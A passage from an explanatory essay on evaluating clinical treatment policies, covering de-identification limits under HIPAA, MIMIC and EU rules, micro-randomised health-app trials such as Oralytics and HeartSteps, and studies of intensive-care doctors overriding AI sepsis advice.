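where $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy, the maximum is over the histories that share a record, and $c_a$ is one weight that stands in for all of theirs under treatment $a$.

"Treat everyone" gives untreated patients a weight of zero whatever their severity, so they drop out of the sum. With $c$ as the stand-in weight for treated patients, what remains is 0.8 × |1.25 − c| for severe cases and 0.2 × |5 − c| for mild ones, or |1 − 0.8c| and |1 − 0.2c|. At c = 1.25, these are 0 and 0.75. As c rises from there, the first grows and the second shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

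$$0.8c-1=1-0.2c\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=2,\quad\Omega=0.6$$

Deleting severity can therefore leave the death rate if everyone were treated uncertain by up to 60 percentage points. For example, suppose a hospital has 200 severe and 800 mild patients, and its doctors treat 160 of each. The released file shows 320 treated patients, of whom 160 died. If the deaths were all the treated severe patients, treating everyone would lead to 200 deaths, a rate of 20%. But the file would be the same if the deaths were all the treated mild patients, and then treating everyone would lead to 800 deaths, a rate of 80%.

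The figure of 0.6 is the worst case over all the records that such a hospital might hold. For the 1,000 patients in the original example, the range is narrower. In the released file, 185 of 500 treated patients died. Since doctors treated half of all patients, an analyst who knows the 80% and 20% treatment rates can infer that 400 of those 500 were severe cases. If none of the 100 treated mild patients died, the death rate under "treat everyone" is 23.1%. If all of them died, it is 60.6%. The earlier range of 18.5% to 68.5% was wider because it assumed no knowledge of the treatment rates. By the same reasoning, the death rate under "treat no one" is between 11.3% and 45%. These ranges overlap so much that an analyst cannot tell from the file whether the drug saves lives, however many similar patients the hospital adds.

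The hospital could repair the file by adding one column with each treated patient's weight. In this example the column would reveal severity, since a weight of 1.25 means a severe case. In a real hospital, hundreds of measurements might affect the chance of treatment, and a single column could replace them all. Outsiders would have to trust the hospital's calculation, though, and if its analysts overlooked severity, the file would reproduce the misleading death rate of 37%.

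The theorem covers one decision, although the history before it can have any level of detail. It does not extend to sequences such as hourly vasopressor decisions, where each treatment changes the patient's later states. It also assumes that the hospital reduces the records by a fixed rule, without adding random noise. Lee and colleagues identify what an evaluation needs but not whether publishing it is safe, and they mention weighing these needs against privacy as a further problem.

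### Video recommendations and step counts

Lee and colleagues tested the approach on KuaiRec, a dataset from a video app that records nearly every user's response to nearly every video, so they could check their answers against the truth. They set up 24 tasks, each with four, six or eight candidate videos, and supposed that the app had chosen among them at random. The outcome was whether the user watched the video to the end.

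The initial release kept only two rough measures of how active each user was. The team then sorted the released records into at most 64 categories, using several different groupings, and calculated the range of possible answers for six comparisons between four recommendation policies. A comparison counted as settled if the whole range favoured one policy.

| How the team split the records | Median reduction in mean width | Comparisons settled |
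|---|---|---|
| By evaluation weights | 93% | 57% |
| By predicted ranking of the videos | 66% | 20% |
| By user features, or at random | 26–30% | 4–5% |

Every settled comparison favoured the policy that was better in the complete data. The weight-based split kept its advantage when the team matched the splits on a standard measure of information. It reduced the worst-case range by about 20%, while splits by ranking, by user features or at random reduced it by at most about 2%. With 64 categories, 43% of the comparisons were still unsettled.

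Grouping users by what the four policies would recommend worked as well as the team's own procedure. This is unsurprising, because those recommendations determine the weights when the app chooses at random. The hospital problem is harder because doctors do not choose treatments at random. The team proves that its procedure leaves a worst-case range at most twice the smallest achievable in the available data, but only if doctors were equally likely to give any particular treatment to all patients who share a released record, a condition that the severe and mild patients above do not meet.

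The second example uses data from HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. The next section discusses its trials. A later version of the app used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. The original data include this 40-minute total and a count for each minute. Lee and colleagues removed the total, grouped the minute counts into blocks and asked whether an analyst could still tell which side of the threshold a person was on.

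The answer was unclear at about 6.6% of 6,590 moments with five-minute blocks, and at about 49% with 30-minute blocks. A block can straddle the start of the 40-minute period, so the analyst cannot tell which of the block's steps to count. Restoring the single total resolved every unclear case without finer timestamps. A hospital that has to coarsen its timestamps could similarly record how old the last blood pressure reading was at each dose.

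Neither example uses hospital records. KuaiRec has no confounding by illness and no sequence of treatments. The HeartSteps analysis used no treatments or outcomes, so it tested whether one distinction survived, not whether a policy evaluation did.

### HIPAA and de-identification

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals share identifiable records. Once a hospital has de-identified the records, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer limits their use. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two ways to de-identify records.

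Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most geographical detail below state level and every part of a date except the year, even for laboratory tests. Ages over 89 go into a single group. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. A file with only the year of each event would not show whether a blood pressure reading came before or after a drug given in the same year.

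Under the second method, Expert Determination, a qualified person documents that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small", for which HHS sets no numerical threshold. The expert may delete values, replace them with broader categories or change them slightly at random. Deleting and broadening values make different patients' records identical, so whether this harms an evaluation depends on those patients' weights. Experts sometimes delete a distinctive patient's whole record, which could remove one of the few examples of a rare treatment and so reduce overlap.

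The expert route allows a compromise, because demographic details carry much of the risk of identifying patients. According to HHS, date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode single out more than half of US residents, whereas year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the postcode single out about 0.04%. HHS regards blood pressure and the minutes between drug doses as lower risks because, although they may be unique to a patient, few people have access to another source to match them against. An expert might therefore coarsen the demographics and keep the clinical timing. HHS also allows different versions of the same data for different recipients if nobody can combine them to identify a patient, so a hospital could prepare a version for a particular evaluation.

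De-identification under HIPAA protects privacy, though HHS says some risk always remains. It does not protect data quality or causal validity. HHS acknowledges that the process loses information and says that the usefulness of the data does not affect whether a release meets the standard.

### What MIMIC keeps and loses

MIMIC is a series of databases from the Boston hospital whose records trained the AI Clinician. Its curators followed Safe Harbor but kept each patient's events in order by shifting all of that patient's dates by the same random amount (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Two measurements taken four hours apart in the hospital are still four hours apart in the database, so researchers can tell which readings preceded a dose.

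Comparisons between patients over time are less reliable. Two patients with an admission date in 2130 may have entered the hospital years apart. The curators therefore label each patient with a three-year period, such as 2011–2013, so that researchers can allow for changes in medical practice. A three-year period may be too coarse. Suppose doctors raised their use of a drug from 20% of patients to 80% midway through 2012, just as nursing improved. Patients from before and after the change would share a label, but their weights under "treat everyone" would be 5 and 1.25, the same damaging pair as in the severity example.

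Data releases also lose information for reasons other than privacy. The 2024 documentation, *MIMIC-IV* by Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, states that the curators removed audit trails to simplify analysis. The microbiology table contains only final interpretations, although laboratories typically sent doctors interim results first, so an analyst studying antibiotics might miss the result that prompted a prescription.

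Some information has to be added to health records before the identifiers are removed. The curators used names, birth dates and social security numbers to match patients to state death records, which raised the number of recorded deaths among intensive-care patients from 8,223 to 23,844. An outside researcher could not have made those matches from the released data. The database omits deaths more than a year after a patient's last discharge, so researchers can use it to evaluate one-year survival but not five-year survival.

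To use MIMIC, researchers must complete a course in research on human subjects and sign a data use agreement, according to MIMIC's website. The licence from PhysioNet, the repository that hosts the data, restricts use to scientific research and requires users to report anything that might identify a patient and to share the code behind their publications. Credentialed access protects privacy, and the shared code helps other teams find processing errors.

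Releasing health records does not guarantee their quality. The curators deliberately left the data uncleaned, so implausible values may remain. In one 2024 release, the codes for some laboratory tests changed by mistake, and the curators corrected them in the next version. No one checks before granting access whether the records can support a causal conclusion.

### The European Health Data Space

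The European Union is planning a system in which researchers work with health data where it is held instead of receiving a copy. The European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* page sets out the timetable. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but its rules on research use apply only from March 2029 for most data, including electronic health records, and from March 2031 for genomic data and some other categories. Inside Privacy, a legal news site, lists clinical trial data among the later categories. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt several of the detailed rules. Countries outside the EU can apply to join from March 2035.

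A researcher will need a permit from a health data access body and will work inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which nobody may download personal data. The law forbids any attempt to re-identify patients. Researchers will receive anonymised data, but if that is insufficient for their purpose, they may use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

Lee and colleagues' theorem could help an applicant show that anonymised data are insufficient. The applicant would name the policies to compare and show that anonymisation merges patients with different weights. This would be more precise than a general request for more detail, but it would work only for single decisions, and someone with access to the full records would have to calculate the weights.

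The European system mainly protects privacy. It should also improve data quality somewhat, through catalogues that describe the available datasets and common standards for record systems. A permit will allow a researcher to use the records for a stated purpose, but it won't show that the records can support a causal answer.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act deals mainly with the quality of the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Its requirements do not apply yet. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the setting where the system will operate, so a policy trained on Boston records would need evidence that those records suit the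 hospital adopting it.

Developers must also have data management practices that cover where the data came from, how they cleaned and aggregated them, what they assume the data measure, and any gaps or likely biases. This would require them to explain, for example, the use of four-hour blocks in sepsis records.

Accurate, representative data can still give the wrong answer. The 1,000 drug records without the severity column contain no errors and cover the whole patient population. A regulator could object that they are incomplete for choosing treatment, or that the missing severity is a bias likely to affect patients' health. Article 10's wording supports that reading but does not require it, because it mentions neither confounding nor overlap. The article protects data quality directly, but it protects causal validity only if developers or regulators interpret it that way. It adds little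 to privacy protection, mainly a requirement to consider why any personal data were originally collected.

### Would secure access remove the trade-off?

If approved researchers can analyse full records in a secure environment, nobody has to decide in advance which distinctions to keep. This is a strong objection to designing releases around particular evaluations, because a file tailored to one comparison may be useless for the next. Researchers with full records can change the question, rebuild the timeline or check how the hospital calculated its weights. If a hospital can offer this access safely, it is a better basis for evaluation than a reduced file. The European system will only partly provide this access, because researchers there will start with anonymised data.

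Secure access can't provide data on a confounder that nobody recorded or on patients who have opted out. Suppose half of the severe patients in the drug example withdraw their records. Mild cases then make up two-thirds of the data, so the estimated death rate under "treat everyone" falls from 25% to 18.3%. The hospital could correct this by publishing the total number of severe patients. No such correction is available if people opt out for unrecorded reasons related to their health.

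Consent also remains unsettled. The Boston hospital's ethics board waived individual consent for MIMIC. De Barros (2024) writes in *The European Health Data Space* that the European rules let patients opt out but do not require their consent, and the Commission adds that some important public-interest uses may continue even after a patient opts out. The 2024 MIMIC documentation refers to studies in which patients almost uniformly agreed that de-identified data should be used to improve medicine, but those patients were not agreeing to let researchers examine their full records. A secure environment makes misuse less likely but does not settle whether patients should have to give permission.

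Reproducing a result also becomes harder when the data cannot leave the hospital. Another team needs its own permit, the same version of the records and the original code, just as anyone repeating the Korean stroke study needs the registry's approval. The hospital could keep a frozen copy of the records so that other teams can use the same version. It could also publish a reduced file with the weights, which would let anyone repeat the final calculation. Finding a mistake in the weights would still require access to the full records.

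## Adaptive health messages: randomising during deployment

Some health apps randomise when they send people encouragement and store the probabilities they used. An analyst then knows how each decision was made, whereas an analyst working from hospital records has to infer why doctors treated one patient and not another. These apps are the strongest counterexample to the idea that a learned policy needs old records that support causal conclusions, because their developers collect data that support such conclusions while the system runs.

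Useful old records may not exist. Before the trial of Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, its developers had data on 32 people who had used an electronic toothbrush for 28 days. Nobody in that study received a message (*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, 2022), so there was no overlap, and no method could have estimated the effect of a message from those data alone.

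### HeartSteps and the micro-randomised trial

A randomised trial usually assigns each person once, to a treatment or a comparison group, but a micro-randomised trial assigns each person again at every decision time, often hundreds of times. The first trial of HeartSteps, the walking app from the previous section, enrolled 37 adults for 42 days, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*. The app randomised whether to suggest some activity up to five times a day, allowing 210 decisions per person and 7,770 in total.

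Gazi and colleagues report that the chance of a suggestion was 60% each time and that the outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The probabilities did not adapt during this trial. The team first wanted to estimate the effect of suggestions and how it changed over the six weeks.

The app sent nothing if a person was unavailable, for example because they were already walking. The estimated effect therefore applies only to moments when people were available. It also applies only to people who already use the app, so it cannot show whether having the app is better than not having it.

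For the second trial, in people with mildly raised blood pressure, the team added a learning algorithm. Each participant had a separate copy, which started from assumptions based on the first trial. The reward combined steps in the next half hour with an estimate, based on first-trial data, of how a suggestion would affect later activity. The algorithm still chose at random, with probabilities kept away from 0 and 1. Gazi and colleagues think this probably reduced the short-term benefit to participants but made the data more useful for designing the next version. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long HeartSteps trial that also randomises suggestions repeatedly.

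### Why logged probabilities rule out confounding

Suppose an app sends a prompt with probability 0.8 to people who have brushed poorly in the past week and 0.2 to people who have brushed well. Suppose also that a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing in both groups.

| Recent brushing | Prompt | Occasions | Average brushing (seconds) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Sent | 800 | 50 | 1.25 |
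| Poor | Not sent | 200 | 40 | 5 |
| Good | Sent | 200 | 110 | 5 |
| Good | Not sent | 800 | 100 | 1.25 |

In the raw data, people brush for 62 seconds on average after a prompt and 88 seconds without one, so prompts appear harmful. Dividing each brushing time by the probability that the app would take the action it took corrects the averages to 80 seconds with a prompt and 70 without, so prompts add 10 seconds.

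The calculation is the same as in the drug example, but here the weights come from the program's log. An analyst could delete the column for recent brushing and still get the right answer, as long as the log includes the probability for each decision. A bad night's sleep may affect how long someone brushes, but it can affect the random draw only through information the program used, which the logged probability already accounts for.

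Oralytics kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, so no single-decision weight could exceed 1/0.2 = 5. For a fixed rule applied to one decision at a time, the effective sample size is therefore at least about 20% of the decisions, compared with 0.21% of patients for the stroke policy.

Longer sequences are still hard to evaluate, as they were with the sepsis records, because with two decisions a day the combined weight for a week can reach about 6 billion. Randomising removes confounding and works best for estimating the immediate effect of one message, but it does not supply enough matching histories to evaluate a long course of treatment.

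### The Oralytics trial

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. It ran from September 2023 to July 2024, after a pilot with 10 people (*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, 2024). Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used an app for 70 days. The algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, for a total of 140 decisions per person. A prompt might offer a small gift, a donation to the person's chosen charity, or feedback on their brushing.

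The state consisted of the time of day, the person's average brushing over the past week, how often they had received prompts in that week and whether they had opened the app the day before. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, give the reward as $R=Q-C$, where $Q$ is brushing in seconds and $C$ is a cost for sending a prompt:

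$$C=\xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar B>b]\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A>a_1]+\xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A>a_2]$$

Here $\bar B$ is recent brushing and $\bar A$ is the recent frequency of prompts. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The first term discourages prompts to people who already brush well and have had many prompts, and the second discourages prompts to anyone who has had too many. The cost is zero when no prompt is sent.

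Every Sunday the algorithm used all participants' data to update its estimate of how much a prompt would add to the reward in each state. A function then converted that estimated advantage, $x$, into a probability of sending:

$$\rho(x)=0.2+\frac{0.6}{[1+c\,e^{-bx}]^{k}}$$

The constants $b$, $c$ and $k$ set the shape of the curve (this $b$ is not the brushing threshold above). The algorithm averaged $\rho(x)$ over the uncertainty in $x$, then made the random draw.

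To test whether the algorithm had learned anything real, the team examined 16 states. For each, they simulated 500 trials in which prompts had no advantage in that state, and compared the results with the actual trial. The evidence suggested that prompts helped in the evening for people who had brushed for about 28 seconds on average, had received few prompts and had not opened the app, but did not help in the morning for people who had brushed for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third state, prompts had seemed increasingly effective as the trial went on, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance.

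These checks are useful, but with 16 states to examine, one could easily stand out by chance. They also do not establish that prompts improved brushing overall. Trella and colleagues left the trial's planned main analysis to later work, and no report of it appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### Prompts that arrived too late

Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found a problem with the timing. The app scheduled prompts using the brushing times that participants had reported at the start. There were 1,808 half-day windows with both a prompt and a brushing session, and in 47.6% of them the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. (Trella and colleagues say the app sent prompts an hour before the reported time, while Gullapalli and colleagues say it sent them at that time.)

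In the sepsis records, timing errors could make a helpful drug look harmful. They do less damage here because the algorithm randomised each prompt before the person brushed in that window, so a late prompt was not a response to the brushing. Late prompts only dilute the estimated effect. If a timely prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing, a late one adds nothing and about half are late, the average effect is about 5 seconds. An analyst could estimate the effect of timely prompts by excluding every window in which the person had already brushed by the scheduled prompt time, whether or not the app sent a prompt. This requires accurate times for both the brushing and the scheduled prompt, so data governance still matters in a randomised system.

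A follow-up trial keeps the probability of a prompt at 0.5 and adapts only the timing, using a separate model of each person's habits. Among the first 20 people to finish, the adaptive time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of the windows when people brushed, compared with 48.8% for the times people had reported. This preliminary result does not show that anyone brushed better.

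### What pooling does to later statistics

The first Oralytics trial pooled participants' data because 140 decisions per person are few to learn from. Trella and colleagues later used a simulator built from the trial data to compare pooling with a separate algorithm for each person. Pooling raised average brushing time only slightly, from 69.4 to 69.7 seconds, and it makes the data harder to analyse.

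When participants share a model, one person's prompts depend on how others responded. If a few early participants happen to brush for longer after prompts, the algorithm raises the probability of a prompt for everyone in a similar state. Repeating the trial with different early participants could produce different probabilities throughout. Participants' records are therefore not independent, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent can be too narrow. Pooling does not reintroduce confounding, because the log still contains the probability of every action.

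Weekly updating can also make the probability of sending a prompt differ by chance from one trial to another, a problem the function $\rho$ is meant to reduce. Standard Thompson sampling, a common learning method, sends a prompt with probability equal to the current estimated chance that a prompt helps. If prompts have no effect in some state, the estimated advantage gets closer to zero as data accumulate, but its uncertainty shrinks too. An estimate slightly above zero in one trial can therefore give a high probability, and one slightly below zero in another trial a low probability, however many people take part. With a smooth curve for $\rho$, estimates near zero on either side give nearly the same probability.

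Gazi and colleagues report that standard methods of inference can fail when a pooled algorithm has an abrupt decision rule and an inaccurate model of the reward. Analysts can calculate valid confidence intervals for some simple pooled algorithms with smooth rules, but the intervals are wider than they would be with independent participants. No such methods exist yet for many other pooled algorithms. The follow-up trial avoids the problem because nobody's prompts depend on another participant's responses.

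### Planned responses to failure

The US National Institutes of Health funded Oralytics and requires such trials to register their plans in advance. The registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), stated that the chance of a prompt would rise where prompts seemed to help and fall where they did not. The team aimed not to change the procedure for setting these probabilities during the trial, so they had to decide beforehand what the system would do when something broke.

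Every morning the system drew up a schedule of prompts for the weeks ahead and made it available to each phone. A phone that could not get a new schedule used its last one. If the system could not build a proper schedule, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5. If data were missing or unreadable, the system stored the data it had but left them out of the weekly update. Trella and colleagues reported the failures that triggered these fallbacks.

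| Failure | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm unavailable for two days, November 2023 | 23 | Stored schedule |
| Algorithm unavailable for two days, January 2024 | 24 | Stored schedule |
| Database connection lost on three occasions | 1, 1 and 5 | Probability of 0.5 |
| App data missing or unreadable on two occasions, eight days in all | 1 each time | Data left out of update |

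A random fallback keeps the causal comparison valid as long as the log records which probability applied. Phones fetched new schedules only when participants opened the app, so people who rarely opened it were often on an old schedule. If an analyst used that morning's probability instead of the one from the old schedule, the weights for these participants would be wrong.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems into three levels. Red problems affect participants or the scientific value of the data and need immediate attention. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green ones need documenting for later analysis. The Oralytics system emailed the developers about errors, and staff checked a dashboard every day. They also looked for anyone who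 had gone a week with no prompts or with a prompt at every decision. They found no such cases, but one would not necessarily have meant a fault, because a person whose probability of a prompt at each decision stayed at 0.2 would have a 4% chance of a week without prompts.

The fallbacks did not catch every failure. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another part of the system had sent schedules out before all of them were ready, so some phones received blank ones. The system also saved seven participants' data incorrectly, which made the data unusable. In MiWaves, a similar trial of an app to reduce cannabis use, staff removed fraudulent participants on the first day but the algorithm did not receive the new list, so some people got the decision meant for someone else. An error like this undermines the causal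 comparison if the log records the wrong probability for a person.

Participants also need a way to stop the messages. They can turn off notifications or delete the app, and research rules let them leave a trial at any time. This protects them but changes who remains. If the people most tired of the messages leave in the third week, later estimates describe only the more tolerant participants, though randomisation still gives a fair comparison among them.

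A messaging system can also fail to stop when it should. Gullapalli and colleagues excluded ten Oralytics participants because faulty synchronisation with their phones had led to messages outside the 70-day trial period. The schedules stored to guard against missing messages may have contributed. Trella and colleagues' 2024 account says that each schedule covered the next 70 days, so one fetched late in the trial would continue after the end unless something cancelled it.

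### Short-term responses and tired users

Oralytics measured brushing within 24 hours of a decision, while dental disease develops over years. Better brushing is a plausible route to healthier teeth. The measure in MiWaves was less directly connected to its goal, because the system optimised engagement with the app, assuming that engaged users would use less cannabis. Zhao points out that many such systems optimise a short-term response and treat its effect on lasting health as a separate question. Randomising identifies the effect on the outcome the developers chose, but does not establish whether they chose the right outcome.

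A prompt can also work today but make later prompts less effective. Suppose it adds 10 seconds to the next brushing session but takes 2 seconds off each of the following 14. The person then brushes for 18 seconds less overall. The cost term in the Oralytics reward is meant to discourage such prompts, but it is only the designers' approximation. Analysts can use the same random draws to estimate delayed effects, though the effects of many overlapping prompts are harder to separate.

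The follow-up Oralytics trial should give better evidence because it has a comparison group without the personalised coaching. Its main outcome, according to a registry listing on Veeva, is the change in how often and how long people brush over 19 weeks. Even a clear improvement in brushing would not show that participants had less dental disease. According to the listing, reinforcement learning adjusts the timing, frequency and content of the messages, which conflicts with Gullapalli and colleagues' account of a fixed probability. Until that conflict is resolved, it is unclear which version of the system the trial tested.

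### When random assignment is acceptable

Researchers usually justify random assignment in medicine by clinical equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which option is better. Nobody knows whether a prompt this evening will help a particular person brush their teeth, and the wrong choice would do little harm. Participants also agree to the randomisation beforehand. But whether randomising is acceptable depends on the message's content, since randomly withholding a reminder to take insulin could do serious harm.

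Zhao notes that the rapid randomisation possible in a mobile app would be unethical for a high-risk treatment. A program that made hourly vasopressin decisions with the Oralytics bounds would withhold the drug for at least an hour from one patient in five, and for at least two hours from one in 25, even when its estimates strongly favoured treatment and the doctors agreed. Many patients in septic shock are also too ill to give consent.

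Some randomisation is acceptable even when the stakes are high. The VASSPR trial, described earlier, randomly assigns groups of doctors to be advised to add vasopressin at either a lower or a higher norepinephrine dose. When it began, no completed trial had established the best time to start the drug, so experts could reasonably defend either threshold. The trial does not randomise every hour whether each patient gets the drug.

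An adaptive algorithm makes equipoise harder to maintain, because its purpose is to reduce the uncertainty that justified randomising. When it sends a prompt with probability 0.8, it already estimates that sending one is better. Withholding the prompt the other 20% of the time is reasonable if it yields better data and the loss is a few seconds of brushing. In a drug trial, independent monitors would need a rule, agreed in advance, for ending the randomisation once one option was clearly better.

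A hospital could randomise only when it is uncertain which option is better, much as HeartSteps randomised only when a person was available. The program might choose randomly between two doses only if both fell within a range that experts dispute and the doctor had confirmed that either was acceptable for that patient. Because randomisation would come after the doctor's judgement, the doctor could rely on unrecorded signs without confounding the comparison. The result would apply only to patients whose doctors accepted either dose, so a policy for other patients would need other evidence.

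## Intensive-care doctors and the power to override

In the design just described, a doctor approves both doses before the program picks one. In intensive care, the program usually recommends a dose first, and the doctor then follows, changes or refuses it. Hospitals and regulators rely on doctors to catch a policy's mistakes by overriding it.

A retrospective score estimates what would happen if every recommendation took effect, so it doesn't account for the fact that doctors can reject them. Several teams have tested how doctors respond to treatment advice, but only with written cases or simulated patients. Their results therefore show what doctors decide but not whether patients do better.

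### How far advice moves a prescription

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written sepsis cases each and asked them to prescribe doses of fluid and vasopressor. For some cases, the doctors saw only the patient's details. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, what the AI Clinician recommended, or that recommendation with a chart of the measurements that had most influenced it.

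The AI Clinician's advice shifted doses by an average of 90 ml of fluid an hour and 0.05 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, compared with the doses doctors chose for the same patients without help. Adding an explanation made almost no difference (85 ml and 0.05). Seeing other doctors' prescriptions shifted doses by 70 ml and 0.04, a change that was not statistically significant. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the advice more closely.

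These figures measure how much the advice changed doctors' doses, not whether it improved them. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so a shift of 90 ml could help or harm. The advice also made doses more varied between doctors when it was higher than usual practice and more alike when it was lower.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) retrained the AI Clinician on newer records. They then asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients, one of them without the AI's advice. They chose moments when the advice differed from what most doctors had done. The clinicians' decisions fully matched the advice about 42% of the time when they saw it and 33% when they didn't.

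Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the advice throughout, two always accepted some part of it, and three either accepted or rejected it in full. The other twelve negotiated, taking the advice on fluid but not on vasopressors, changing the amount, or delaying part of the treatment to see how the patient responded. A log with only "accepted" and "rejected" as options could not accurately record what half of these clinicians did.

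Eleven clinicians wanted to examine the patient before deciding, for example by using ultrasound or raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help. The policy had no access to such findings. Clinicians also disliked the standard doses and four-hour blocks that resulted from how the developers had prepared the data. One standard dose was 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Some clinicians would not commit to a risky treatment for a full four hours.

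### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Overriding matters most when the advice is dangerous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four unsafe decisions, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated or giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who already had too much. In 984,269 recorded data points, doctors made one of these decisions 21,489 times. The AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times, and a version retrained with a 30-point penalty for unsafe decisions would have made one 18,929 times.

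The penalty helped, but it left nearly 19,000 unsafe recommendations. Zhao warns against representing firm clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because a policy can accept a penalty in exchange for other rewards. A dose limit outside the policy would block the unsafe recommendations. The definitions of unsafe are also rough, since doctors left blood pressure below 55 mmHg untreated more than half the time, more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, and may have had good reasons.

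No doctor saw any advice in that study. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors each treated six patients in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors prescribed, saw advice that the research team had invented, and prescribed again. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were extreme over- or underdoses. Each doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

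Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose themselves. At 83%, about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have reached the patient.

Doctors on a real ward might be less likely to stop unsafe doses, because the unsafe doses in the study were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. In one scenario per doctor, the nurse argued up to three times against the doctor's decision, and two junior doctors switched from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%), but asking protects patients only if a senior doctor is available.

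*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of the same 38 doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times against 704). They looked at the explanations hardly more often (94 times against 75 for each type), though the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. In the main study, doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more after unsafe advice. They may have recognised the doses as extreme, in which case a plausible-looking mistake would be harder to catch. Neither study tested such mistakes.

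### Complex cases with mostly poor advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a different program with 228 US critical-care physicians. The program finds 100 similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 patients, it scored higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling. In two of the team's four groups of complex cases, this advantage was significantly smaller, and the estimates tended to favour the doctors.

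Confounding may be part of the reason. A sample screen in the paper recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off vasopressors, because similar patients treated this way died least often. Those patients may already have been recovering.

For the experiment, five experts first rated every possible treatment in six complex cases. A decision counted as optimal if it had the top rating. The team randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice, and each physician also decided one case without advice.

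| Advice shown | Optimal if always followed | Optimal in practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, and better than physicians who saw options to avoid. However, no kind of advice was significantly better than no advice (p = 0.077 for the single recommendation).

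When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar treatment, such as one with the same fluid but a different use of vasopressors, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than less similar ones. Yet they copied poor recommendations exactly about as often as good ones. A few wrote that the recommendation made them think harder about the patient, and one reported feeling "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". If the benefit came from a second look at the case, a reminder to reconsider might work equally well, but the experiment had no group that received only a reminder.

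### What reaches the patient is a joint decision

Zhao points out that doctors' responses create a joint policy. Let $\rho(r\mid h)$ be the chance that the program recommends treatment $r$ to a patient with history $h$, and $\delta(a\mid h,r)$ the chance that the doctor then gives treatment $a$. The patient receives treatment $a$ with probability

$$\pi_J(a\mid h)=\sum_r \rho(r\mid h)\,\delta(a\mid h,r)$$

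Evaluating the joint policy requires knowing $\delta$, which depends on the doctor, the display and the time available. It may also change when the program changes, because a doctor who has just seen three bad recommendations will probably treat the fourth differently. The most direct test is to randomise whether doctors see the advice and compare their patients' outcomes. Randomising by ward may be better than by patient, since doctors can apply what they learn from the advice about one patient to the next.

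Suppose the advice is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors correct 60% of these, leaving errors in 4% of cases. If doctors also replace 5% of the good advice with something worse, they add errors in another 4.5% of cases (5% of 90%). The total is then 8.5%, slightly better than the 10% from always following the advice. If they replace 15% of the good advice with something worse, they add 13.5% and the total rises to 17.5%, so patients would be better off if nobody could override the advice.

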